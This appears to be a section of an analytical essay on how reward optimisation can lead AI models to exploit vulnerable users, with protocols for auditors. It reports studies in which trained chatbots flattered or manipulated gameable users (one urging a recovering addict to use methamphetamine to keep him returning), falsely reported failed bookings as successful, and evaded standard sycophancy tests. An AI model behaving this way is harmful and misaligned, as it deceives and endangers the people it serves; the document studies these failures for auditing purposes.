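Chance is a weak rival explanation, however. Paul Rosenbaum, who developed Fisher's advice into a method for designing studies, stresses that in a good design, competing theories lead to conflicting predictions. If a system was trained for engagement, we would expect lonely people to suffer more harm, but we would expect the same if they simply used the system more. Testing ten more groups of lonely people wouldn't help separate these explanations. Testing lonely people who dislike flattery might, because optimisation for approval should reduce the flattery they receive, while heavier use would expose them to more of it.

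### A protocol for testing a candidate objective

For an AI system, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Name the candidate objective precisely ("thumbs-up ratings given within the conversation", say, rather than "engagement"), along with its main competitors and the harmful behaviour to measure.
2. Define the groups by features that users had before they encountered the system.
3. Sample outputs from the base policy, or from a similar model, in response to each group's typical messages.
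4. Score the outputs with the reward model or a stand-in, and calculate each group's reward gap.
5. Record the predicted direction for each group, the order of the groups, the groups where no effect is expected, and the results that would count as failure. Deposit this record somewhere that stamps it with the date.
6. Measure the behaviour.

The second step matters because the treatment can change who belongs to a group. The ICEMAN manual describes a trial of intensive insulin therapy in which the therapy seemed to increase mortality among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and reduce it among those who stayed longer. But the therapy shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were no longer comparable. Grouping people by whether they use a chatbot for three hours a day has the same problem if optimisation increases use, but grouping them by age or by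 a questionnaire completed before they first use the chatbot avoids it.

The record also has to state the scale on which the investigator will measure change. According to Schandelmaier and colleagues, a diabetes prevention programme reduced risk by a similar proportion in every group of patients, but the absolute reduction was much larger among those at high risk. The size of the tilt's effect also depends on the scale. At β = 1, a group with a reward gap of 2 and a base rate of 1% rises 6 percentage points to 7%, while a group with a gap of only 0.5 but a base rate of 40% rises 12 points to 52%. The group with the larger gap changes more in log-odds, as predicted, but less in percentage points, so an investigator who is free to choose the scale afterwards could report either success or failure.

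Groups where the investigator expects no effect are useful because many other possible causes, such as a general decline in the system's quality, would affect them too. Their messages need to look different from everyone else's, because otherwise the behaviour could carry over to them through shared parameters, and a correct hypothesis would appear to fail. The investigator also needs to state how large a difference still counts as "no effect", since a measured difference is almost never exactly zero, and the sample must be large enough to detect any larger difference.

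### Choosing groups that separate two objectives

Approval and return visits are easy to confuse, because people often come back to a product they like. Suppose a company trained the thumbs-up assistant either on ratings or on whether users return within a week. To tell which, the investigator looks for people who rate the assistant highly but don't return, or who rate it poorly but do.

People whose plans take years to fail, such as those making a poor pension investment, may rate agreement highly and keep coming back, so they don't help to separate the two objectives, ratings and return visits. People planning a repair for the same afternoon may also rate agreement highly, but stop using the assistant once the repair goes wrong. People who repeatedly seek reassurance mark easy agreement down because it doesn't convince them, then return the next day to ask again. For a fourth group, neither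 ratings nor return visits depend on the answer.

The table gives invented figures for these groups. Ratings count as +1 or −1, as before, and a return visit counts as 1.

| Group | Thumbs-up after agreement / correction | Approval gap | Return after agreement / correction | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planners | 90% / 30% | +1.2 | 80% / 50% | +0.3 |
| Same-day repairers | 80% / 40% | +0.8 | 30% / 60% | −0.3 |
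| Repeat askers | 35% / 55% | −0.4 | 85% / 65% | +0.2 |
| Indifferent users | 50% / 50% | 0 | 60% / 60% | 0 |

Both objectives predict more agreement with the long-term planners and no change for the indifferent users. Training for approval should increase agreement with the same-day repairers and reduce it with the repeat askers, while training for return visits should do the reverse. Only the two middle rows therefore distinguish the objectives, so an investigator with a limited budget should spend most of it on those groups. Outsiders almost never know how hard the company optimised (β), but the predicted directions don't depend on it, provided that reward is roughly constant within each kind of answer.

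### The sign test on prompts

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward scores can predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall. They used a public collection of factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers. They instructed the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Public reward models then scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers supporting the user's view had the higher average score. This proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply, and similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

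They then sorted the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate model. As N increased, the share of selected answers that were sycophantic rose on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and fell on the others.

Part of this result was guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, and the covariance theorem has an exact version for best-of-N. But the theorem concerns answers that the selecting model itself produces. The researchers measured the gap on answers that a different model had written to specification, and it could easily have failed to carry over to them. It did carry over, which suggests that an auditor can predict the direction of a change from a small scoring exercise, without access to the model that a company will optimise. The theory also sets the dividing line at zero, so nobody could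 have moved it to improve the result.

It is less certain what the gap measures. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly or confidently, and reward models may give higher scores to those qualities. Shapira and colleagues mention this problem but did not control for length or strength of sentiment. If ordinary sycophantic answers have the same style, the forecast could still be right, but the cause might not be that the reward favours agreement.

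The test also provides little evidence about training. The researchers compared the separate model with a version of it trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and found more sycophancy after training. However, they report this result only for all the prompts combined, so we can't tell whether sycophancy rose on one set of prompts and fell on the other. Luo and colleagues' work on robots provides better evidence that reward scores can be used to predict the effects of training, since they made most of their predictions before the training runs.

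### From prompts to people

Shapira and colleagues divided prompts into groups, but the argument from concentrated harm is about groups of people. Effects can differ greatly between prompts without differing between groups of users. Suppose that optimisation raises sycophancy by 20 percentage points on prompts that favour agreement and lowers it by 10 points on the rest. If 35% of every group's prompts favour agreement, sycophancy rises by an average of half a point in every group. If 60% of one group's prompts favour agreement, it rises by 8 points in that group. The prediction about people therefore depends on who sends which prompts, which a fixed set of trivia questions can't show.

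Researchers could give members of each group the same bad plan and ask them to request advice on it in their own words. A reward model would score answers to each message that endorse the plan and answers that correct it, and the researchers would record a predicted direction for each group before training a system on those scores. Participants would also rate some of the answers. If two groups' ratings differ but the reward model's scores don't, the messages may contain too few cues for the reward model to tell the groups apart, and training on those scores shouldn't produce the predicted difference. That result would show that the groups' preferences alone are a poor guide to how the system will treat them.

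### Predicting without the reward model

Outsiders can use public reward models in place of commercial ones, though these are often larger and trained on private data. Shapira and colleagues found that three models favoured agreement on similar proportions of prompts, but this is only mildly reassuring, because two models can each favour agreement on 35% of prompts without favouring it on the same ones. A cautious outsider would score each group's messages with several models and record a prediction only where the models all give the same direction.

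Alternatively, the outsider could ask people in each group to choose between agreeing and correcting answers. Developers often turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their rewards. If the model fits, the reward gap is the average of these log-odds over pairs containing one answer of each kind. Simply counting wins can lead to the wrong prediction. Suppose that 85% of agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, while the other 15% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 55% of comparisons overall, which suggests that optimisation would increase it, but the average log-odds are −0.16, so weak optimisation would reduce it.

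Knowing who supplies the ratings may also help predict sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favour sycophancy more when people rate answers to their own questions, because those people are likely to share any mistaken belief in the question. If so, a company that trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings should produce a more sycophantic assistant than one that pays independent raters, other things being equal. The paper doesn't test this, but an outsider could make a dated prediction from it using only a company's public description of its feedback system.

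Outsiders can rarely predict the size of a change without knowing β and the base policy. They may also be unaware of safety training that counteracts the change. A failed prediction could then mean that the hypothesis was wrong or that the stand-in was poor, and outsiders will be tempted to blame the stand-in. The record should therefore state beforehand how they will check the stand-in, for instance by testing whether it correctly predicts some harmless habit of the system, such as giving longer answers to certain groups.

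### Adjusting the objective until it fits

A dated prediction is of little use if the investigator can redefine the objective after seeing the results. "Engagement" is especially easy to redefine because it can mean clicks, replies, time spent, return visits or subscriptions. If an outcome can rise or fall in each of four groups, there are 16 possible patterns. An investigator who tries six definitions of engagement, each predicting a different pattern, will match a random result about 38% of the time.

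Mixed objectives are even more flexible. Suppose the investigator of the thumbs-up assistant decides, after seeing the results, that the company rewarded return visits plus w times approval. The reward gap is then 0.8w − 0.3 for the same-day repairers and 0.2 − 0.4w for the repeat askers. If w is below 0.375, agreement falls with the repairers and rises with the askers. If w is above 0.5, both directions reverse, and in between, agreement rises with both groups. Every combination except a fall in both groups therefore fits some positive value of w, so comparing the two groups, which was supposed to distinguish between the objectives, can now rule out very little.

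An objective with as many adjustable weights as there are groups can usually reproduce any set of shifts exactly, if the weights can be negative. A real test needs more groups than adjustable weights, or weights taken from another source, such as a company's published ranking code.

Commercial objectives are often mixtures, so a revised hypothesis may well be correct. The investigator should report the original failure alongside the revision and treat the new objective as untested. The next test should use groups whose results did not inform the revision, because more data from the same groups would probably repeat the pattern that prompted it. In the example, the investigator could fix w at 0.45, find a new group with an approval gap of +0.5 and a return gap of −0.4, and predict that agreement will fall there.

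## Exploiting vulnerability without representing it

An investigator can use surveys or test ratings to identify which users reward a harmful answer. A deployed assistant has only the user's messages and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. Training can therefore single out gameable users only through cues that they show more often than other people, and these cues may have nothing to do with vulnerability.

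### When a cue makes harm pay

Suppose that a share q of the users who show a certain cue are gameable, and that the assistant has no other way to tell these users apart. Write Δ₁ for the reward gap of gameable users and Δ₂ for everyone else's. Training maximises average reward, so its effect on users with the cue depends on a weighted average of the gaps:

expected reward gap = q × Δ₁ + (1 − q) × Δ₂

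This average takes the place of the reward gap in the tilt formula, so harmful behaviour becomes more common whenever it is positive. If gameable users reward the behaviour (Δ₁ > 0) and other users punish it (Δ₂ < 0), solving for q gives

q > −Δ₂ / (Δ₁ − Δ₂)

The thumbs-up assistant has gaps of +2 and −2, so the threshold is 2/4, or one half. If the assistant can't tell its 1,000 users apart, q is the agreement group's share, 10%. The expected gap is then −1.6, and training makes the assistant agree less with everybody.

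Now suppose that 80 of the 100 users in the agreement group write after midnight, while only 20 of the 900 in the correction group do. With a base rate of 2% and β = 2, the results are:

| Time of writing | Users | Share gameable | Expected reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After midnight | 100 | 80% | +1.2 | 18.4% |
| Other times | 900 | 2.2% | −1.9 | 0.04% |

Neither the objective nor the assistant's input represents vulnerability. The assistant agrees with almost a fifth of the bad plans that arrive after midnight because most of the people who send them approve when it agrees. The 20 night-time users who prefer correction get the same bad advice, however often they rate it down. The 20 members of the agreement group who write at other times get almost none.

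The threshold is lower if other users hardly mind the harmful behaviour. With a gap of −0.2 for the correction group, it would fall to 1/11, or about 9%. Because 10% of the 1,000 users are gameable, agreement would then score higher on average even if the assistant treated all users alike.

We can also ask how much more common a cue has to be among gameable users than among others. If g is the share of all users who are gameable, Bayes' rule gives

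q/(1 − q) = g/(1 − g) × (rate of the cue among gameable users / rate among others)

Harm increases expected reward when these odds exceed −Δ₂/Δ₁, which is 1 in the running example. The cue must therefore be more than 9 times as common among gameable users if they make up 10% of all users, and more than 49 times as common if they make up 2%. Writing after midnight is 36 times as common in the agreement group. Weak cues can also be combined. Three cues that are each four times as common among gameable users, and otherwise unrelated, are together 64 times as common.

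This is why it matters who supplies the ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. When users rate their own conversations, every message contains information about the rater.

### A chatbot therapist trained on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues' experiments are the clearest demonstration of this kind of targeting, although they date from November 2024 and mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then. In each round of training, another language model played the user and rated the current version's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on both with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which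 needs only examples marked good or bad.

The therapy setting covered 12 problems, including gambling, drinking and theft. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a background description for each user. The researchers asked it to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Targeting emerged when only 2% of users were gameable, and it showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. This may be because a description that appears with almost every gameable user and almost nobody else easily passes the cue condition's 49-fold requirement.

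In one comparison, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. A model trained with 10% gameable users told him to take it when his notes described him as overly dependent on the therapist's guidance, but warned him against a relapse when they described him as willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family.

The researchers had asked this model to write out its reasoning before replying. In the harmful case, it wrote that the man depended on it and that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. A model can evidently describe a user's vulnerability when its notes already describe it. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and they found that the reasoning usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

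Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, in which a user hints at the answer to a quiz question or says they like a poem, and a test of toxicity, in which the model completes sentences. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training had been gameable, and the differences from the original model disappeared when only 2% had been. These tests don't contain the descriptions that set off the harmful behaviour, so a model that misbehaves only in response to those descriptions can pass them.

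Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the AI therapist still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Williams and colleagues trained models in three other settings, where every user gave gameable feedback. One model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and when the researchers filtered out such lies, it began talking users out of booking. Others played down the risks of harmful choices or agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. These results make it less likely that the problem was limited to one model or one kind of conversation,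 but they can't show whether the models would target gameable users, because these settings had no other users for comparison.

### Favourite colours and identical openings

Calling a user gullible comes close to telling the model whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four other versions of the therapy setting, each with half of the users gameable:

| What could distinguish gameable users | Result |
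|---|---|
| Fairly clear differences in the opening message, with no background notes | The model learned harmful behaviour faster than with the original descriptions |
| Subtle differences in the opening message, with no background notes | It struggled to tell users apart after one message, but had no trouble with two |
| Nothing in the opening; only later replies differed | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, against 20% with others |
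| Favourite colour: red for gameable users, blue for others | It learned harmful behaviour faster than with explicit gullibility |

The most striking result is that liking red, which has no plausible connection with being easy to manipulate, worked better than a description of gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a model may be more careful with someone described as gullible, and so be less likely to discover the harmful replies that earn high ratings. If so, naming a vulnerability can offer some protection at the start of training. The experiment doesn't show whether the model formed an internal category for people who reward encouragement.

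Because the conversations opened identically, the model had to infer from a user's later replies whether the user was gameable. Those replies were an imperfect cue, and the model often got it wrong. With equal numbers of each type, about 21% of its harmful conversations were with users who were not gameable.

Half of the users were gameable in all four versions, so these results can't simply be combined with the finding about 2%. Suppose the later replies provide a cue that 75% of gameable users and 20% of others show, and only 2% of users are gameable. Only 7% of users who show the cue would then be gameable. If the reward gaps for the two groups were equal and opposite, encouraging everyone who shows the cue would lose far more approval than it gained. Williams and colleagues expect the 75% and 20% figures to change with the share of gameable users. Targeting a small minority probably requires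 either a strong cue, like the original descriptions, or a conversation long enough for weaker cues to accumulate.

### Newer models and real users

Later studies have reused parts of this design. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses three of its settings, including the therapist. In the political setting, the model sees only the user's message, but if the user is gameable, the judge that supplies the reward also sees the user's political beliefs. The reward therefore depends on beliefs that the model has to infer from cues in the message. According to the study's full title, safety training can make harmful behaviour better or worse depending on the design of the environment, which fits the mixed results of Williams and colleagues. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) trained a slightly newer Llama model on feedback from benign and biased simulated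 users, and varied the share of biased users to see how misaligned the assistant would become.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave much newer models a goal by instruction instead of training. They tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They identified which of two options each model recommended by default, then added a sentence to its instructions telling it to get the customer to choose the other. In one case, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund every time until it was instructed to promote the voucher. It then cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

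Each vulnerable customer had a matched control who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues measured how much more the goal increased exploitative replies to the vulnerable customer than to the control. By this measure, 12 of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain. Across the nine open-source models, the extra increase was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for financial strain. For Google's newest Gemini model, it was 19.4 and 21.6 points.

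The basic instruction named only the option to sell, without mentioning the customer's weaknesses, so these models could already turn a disclosure into a sales argument. Training that rewarded sales could build on this ability, but the study doesn't show that such training would strengthen it. The tests were also single exchanges in invented situations, and language models judged the replies.

There were exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it more often, but used financial strain less with customers short of money than with the controls. The open-source models exploited customers who said they understood little about the subject 3.4 points less than those who said they knew it in some detail. Models therefore don't always exploit the disclosures of the people an outsider would call vulnerable.

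The closest evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether someone would respond to a chatbot's message with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They then trained new versions of the chatbot partly on the reward model's scores. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version trained with the most weight on these scores received 28% more Love Reactions than one trained without them. It also became more "bubbly", and too much optimisation produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

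Several conditions for targeting were present. The reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input, so it could pick up many cues. Only about 0.1% of messages received a Love Reaction, and these clustered in certain kinds of conversation, including those where people bonded with the AI. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, and Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to offset this. We can't tell from an overall rise of 28% whether the chatbot changed most with the people who were easiest to please, or whether the change harmed them.

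### Scam advertisements

In one real case, from advertising, the cue is the user's own past mistake. A November 2025 Reuters investigation by Jeff Horwitz, now reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, drew on internal Meta documents. According to these documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match ads to users' interests. One document from December 2024 contains an estimate that Meta's platforms showed, every day, 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud.

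A single click on a scam ad can be strong evidence that a user is easily deceived. Suppose that 5% of users are easily deceived and click on 4% of the scam ads they see, while everyone else clicks on 0.2%. Easily deceived users then make up 51% of those who click on a given ad. If clicks are independent within each group, they make up 95% of those who click on two. A system that predicts clicks from past clicks will send these users more scams without estimating how gullible they are, and each new ad gives them another chance to click.

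Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. He also said that Meta fights fraud and scams "aggressively" because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. These figures concern the total amount of fraud, so they are compatible with the remaining ads still going mainly to people who have clicked before.

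One of Meta's remedies could increase the concentration. The company bans advertisers when it is at least 95% certain of fraud, and charges other suspected scammers more to win the auctions that decide which ads appear. Stone said that scam reports declined in tests of the higher charges. But if an auction ranks ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, a penalty on the bid would first remove scam ads from the screens of people unlikely to click. Fewer people would see the ads, but a larger share of those who did would be easy to deceive.

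### Selection of and selection for

When training produces a system that exploits vulnerable people, a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in the 1980s helps to assess whether training selected the system for exploiting them. Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than those without it, but selection *for* the trait only when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better.

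Sober illustrated the difference with a child's toy. As *From Toys to Games* describes it, the toy contains balls of various sizes and colours, and platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. Only the smallest balls can fall all the way through. If all the smallest balls happen to be red, the toy selects red balls, but it selects them for being small. A small green ball would also have fallen through, and a large red one would not.

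Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, doubted that biology could support such claims. He argued that a claim about what nature selects for could be true only if someone were consciously choosing or if there were general laws about which traits increase fitness, and he denied both. He accepted, though, that the toy's mechanism determines what it selects for. Sober replies that mechanisms in nature can do the same, even when two traits always occur together. The mechanism is easier to examine in AI training because developers choose how to calculate the reward.

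In the colour experiment, the simulated users rated encouragement highly because they were gameable, and their liking for red was only correlated with this. So training selected for encouraging gameable users, while there was only selection of encouraging people who like red. The model still had to respond to colour, because it had no other information about who was gameable. The feature that explains why a behaviour earned reward can therefore differ from the feature that triggers it.

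The same distinction applies to the harm. A user who relapses into gambling is harmed by the chatbot's encouragement, but gives the thumbs-up because being encouraged is pleasant. Training would have rewarded a harmless reply just as much if it had pleased the same users equally. The harm is then incidental because it does not itself raise the objective, although the vulnerable users' approval does. Whether the law should treat such harm as intended is a separate question.

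Scam advertising is less clear-cut. Predicted clicks don't depend on whether anyone loses money, but scammers can afford to keep bidding only if enough people lose money. If the objective includes advertising revenue, the victims' losses help increase that revenue, so there is some selection for the harm itself.

### What a regression can separate

An auditor might test for targeting with a regression, which estimates how behaviour varies with each of several features while holding the others fixed. The assistant that agrees more after midnight agrees overall with 14.7% of bad plans from the agreement group and 0.45% from the correction group, so a regression on vulnerability alone gives a difference of about 14 percentage points. Adding the time of writing reduces this difference to zero, and the coefficient for writing after midnight is about 18 points.

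The second regression correctly describes how the assistant works. Two people who write at the same hour receive the same treatment, whether or not they are gameable. But the vulnerable users' ratings still shaped the assistant's behaviour. The time of writing affects the assistant only because, during training, it predicted who would reward agreement. Adding this cue to the regression removes the path by which those ratings had their effect.

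The assistant can't observe vulnerability directly, so if the coefficient for vulnerability does not fall to zero, the assistant is probably using a cue that the auditor left out. The auditor can add more cues and see whether the coefficient shrinks, but a message contains so many possible cues that a list of them is unlikely to be complete.

A regression can separate the cue from vulnerability only if some users have one without the other. In the midnight example, each of these mismatched groups has 20 people. In the colour experiment, every gameable user liked red and nobody else did, so no amount of data from those users could separate the two. An auditor with access to the model could write new descriptions in which an independent person likes red and a gullible one likes blue. The auditor could tell from the replies which feature the model responds to, but not why it came to respond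 to that feature.

### Restricting what the system can see

The colour experiment shows how a system can still exploit vulnerable people after its designer deletes every mention of vulnerability from its input. To prevent this, the designer would have to ensure that no combination of the remaining cues identifies a group in which q exceeds the threshold. That restriction would also make the system less useful, because information that helps it exploit people can also help it look after them.

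The economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang model this trade-off in *Friend or Foe* (2026). A designer lets an AI decide who receives a treatment that helps some people and harms others. The designer's payoff is +1 for each treated person who is helped, −1 for each treated person who is harmed, and 0 for each person left untreated. The AI either maximises or minimises this payoff, and the designer doesn't know which. The designer can fix the share of people treated and limit how much the AI's covariates (the personal features it observes) reveal about who will benefit.

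Suppose the treatment would help 4/9 of a group, and the designer fixes the share treated at 4/9. If the covariates can reveal exactly who would benefit, an aligned AI treats exactly those people, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI uses the same information to treat only people whom the treatment harms, for a payoff of −4/9. Fudenberg and Liang prove more generally that, when covariates are unrestricted, changing the share treated can improve the best case only by making the worst case worse by an equal amount.

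Restricting the covariates can improve the designer's trade-off between the best and worst cases. Suppose the AI is allowed to learn that someone is certain to benefit, but can never identify anyone whose chance of benefiting is below 1/3. The designer also reduces the share treated to 1/6. The best payoff is now 1/6, and the worst is only −1/18, because at least a third of the people treated will benefit whatever the AI does. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 would not use the AI with unrestricted covariates, but would use it with these limits. In groups where most people would benefit, the ideal restriction is the reverse, with the AI allowed to learn who is certain to be harmed but not who is almost certain to benefit.

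The model also gives reason to doubt limits that apply only to totals. If a company let its assistant endorse at most 2% of risky plans, and 2% of its users were gameable, the assistant could give all of those endorsements to gameable users and the company could still report full compliance.

A misaligned AI in this model does as much damage as it can, whereas an assistant trained on ratings is indifferent to harm and causes it only when harmful responses win approval. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partial alignment for future work, so their worst case is probably too pessimistic for chatbots. But their model is also optimistic in letting the designer choose exactly how informative the covariates are. Nobody knows how to guarantee such control in free conversation, where a user may mention a history of addiction in the third message. A careful assistant needs this information, but one trained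 on ratings could learn to use it as a cue.

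## Measuring differences between groups

An assistant that has learned to use a history of addiction as a cue will answer the same request differently when the user mentions that history. An auditor can check for this by sending the request with and without the detail. This comparison measures differential behaviour, but the auditor needs other experiments to find out whether the system hurts people or whether training made it behave this way.

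### Changing one detail of a request

In a paired test, the auditor writes a set of requests and attaches two descriptions of the user to each, differing only in the trait of interest. The system answers each version several times, because its replies vary, and a person or another model scores every reply as harmful or harmless. The estimate is

differential behaviour = average over requests of (harmful rate with the trait − harmful rate without it)

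Suppose an assistant endorses 24% of bad plans when the user writes "I live alone and have nobody else to ask", but only 9% when the user writes "I live with my family and have already asked them". Since nothing else differs, the change of description caused the 15-point difference. If the auditor had instead compared the first message with one that left out the description, the difference in length might have explained part of the effect. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their control customers the opposite disclosure.

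Ten replies to one plan usually provide less information than one reply to each of ten plans, because replies to the same plan tend to be alike. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore write more plans. The auditor should also score replies for harm, because a different reply can be a better one. For example, recommending a helpline only to people who mention despair is differential behaviour, but it isn't exploitation.

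A paired test measures only one of the three factors in the harm to a group, the rate of harmful behaviour. It also holds the request fixed, whereas real groups make different requests.

### Giving people access at random

To measure the exposure effect, a researcher can randomly choose which volunteers get access to the system, then subtract the average outcome of those without access from the average outcome of those with it. Bai and colleagues show that this difference in means equals the true average effect in expectation. Repeating the calculation within each group gives the exposure effect by group. The average for those with access should include everyone who was offered it, even people who never logged in, because people who choose to use the system may differ from those who don't.

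The answer also depends on what people do without the system. Someone denied one chatbot may use another. In Meta's Lift tests, which advertisers use to find out whether an ad works, the alternative is another ad. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta randomly places some users in a control group. When one of them is about to see the ad, Meta shows the next-best ad in the auction instead. The test therefore measures the effect of the ad compared with its replacement, among the people whom Meta's algorithm selected.

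Burtch and colleagues checked the randomisation in 3,204 Lift tests. They compared test and control users on 14 ordinary features, such as age and number of friends, and on the 72 numbers Meta uses to summarise a user when ranking ads. Only 0.16% of the differences exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful imbalance.

An experiment of this kind can establish that a product hurts teenagers more than adults, but not that optimisation is responsible.

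### Comparing a model before and after training

Anyone who has both versions of a model can send them the same prompts. For each group,

training effect on behaviour = average over the group's prompts of (harmful rate after training − harmful rate before)

Suppose an auditor collects 500 messages about bad plans from each group of the thumbs-up assistant's users and has each version reply once to each message. If agreement rises from 2% to 13.1% in the agreement group, as the tilt predicts at β = 1, the increase is 11.1 points with a standard error of about 1.6. In the correction group, the predicted fall from 2% to 0.28% is 1.7 points with a standard error of about 0.7. A few thousand replies are enough to detect both changes, and the auditor doesn't have to expose anyone to bad advice.

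The prompts should come from the groups themselves, so that they reflect what each group asks. Long conversations are harder to compare, because what a user writes in the fifth message depends on the first four replies. If the auditor feeds the trained model a conversation that the untrained one produced, the result may not resemble real use.

The comparison also measures the effects of everything else that changed between the two versions. If the developer added safety examples while training on ratings, separating the two effects requires experiments that alter only the objective. Outsiders can rarely compare the versions at all unless the developer has published both.

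### Interaction terms and causal forests

When an investigator has named the groups in advance, the usual way to compare effects is a regression with an interaction term:

outcome = a + b × treated + c × group + d × (treated × group)

Here "treated" is 1 for people with access, or for replies from the trained model, and 0 otherwise. The variable "group" is 1 for members of the group of interest and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient d is the effect in that group minus the effect in everyone else. In the original thumbs-up assistant example, where the training effects were +30 points in the group and −5 points in everyone else, the regression would give b = −5 points and d = 35 points.

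An investigator who has dozens of features and no prediction about which ones matter might use a causal forest, a method that Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed. It uses each person's outcome, treatment and features to predict the treatment's effect for any combination of features. Each tree divides people by one feature at a time so that the treatment's effect differs as much as possible between the branches. The tree then estimates the effect in each final branch from people whose outcomes did not influence the divisions. The forest averages the estimates from many trees.

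Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantees for these forests hold only when there are very few features. If the number of features grows as fast as the logarithm of the number of people, no method is guaranteed to find the true pattern without further assumptions. As a rough guide, this limits a study of a million users to about 14 features, and a chat history contains far more.

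Machine learning can also find differences where none exist. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a treatment with no effect on anyone and trained an ordinary random forest on 500 observations. It still predicted effects that varied from person to person.

### Sorting people by their predicted effects

Chernozhukov and colleagues' split-sample method uses such predictions without trusting them. Write S for a person's predicted effect, calculated from one part of the data, and p for the probability of treatment. In the other part, the investigator fits

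outcome = controls + b₁ × (treated − p) + b₂ × (treated − p) × (S − average S)

The coefficient b₁ estimates the average effect. The slope b₂ estimates the covariance between S and the true effects, divided by the variance of S, which makes b₁ + b₂(S − average S) the best linear predictor of the true effects. If S matches the true effects exactly, b₂ is 1. If S is pure noise, or the effect is the same for everyone, b₂ is 0. A slope clearly above zero therefore shows that effects vary and that S partly predicts how, but a slope near zero could mean either that effects don't vary or that S predicts the variation poorly.

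The investigator then sorts people by S into, say, fifths, and estimates the effect in each by comparing treated with untreated people. Finally, the investigator compares the average characteristics of the most and least affected fifths.

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied this to an immunisation campaign in the Indian state of Haryana, which combined small incentives, text reminders and local ambassadors. They compared 25 villages that received the whole package with 78 that received none of it. On average, the package added nearly three measles vaccinations per village per month. It added about 13 in the most affected fifth of villages and reduced them by 8 in the least affected fifth. The slope b₂ was 1.05, so the predictions were good.

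The researchers had not predicted that the package would discourage anyone, and the average effect did not show it. The villages that gained most started with lower immunisation rates. Chernozhukov and colleagues don't conclude that low rates caused the larger effect, since these rates could be a proxy for something else. They suggest that incentives may have undermined the motivation of parents who were already willing.

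Because the method doesn't require accurate predictions, an investigator could replace the machine's predictions with ones calculated from a candidate objective. An investigator who recorded them before seeing any outcomes wouldn't need to split the data. A positive b₂ would mean that training changed the system's behaviour more where the predicted change was larger. Any other cause that affects the same cases would also produce a positive b₂, so the test is better for rejecting an objective than for confirming one.

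### Bias in the estimated effect on a group

Regulators and courts usually ask about a group they have defined themselves, such as minors. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that averaging a model's predictions of individual effects over such a group can give the wrong answer, even when the data come from a randomised experiment. A model trained to fit the whole population pulls its predictions towards the overall average. Its errors may cancel out across the population but not within a small group.

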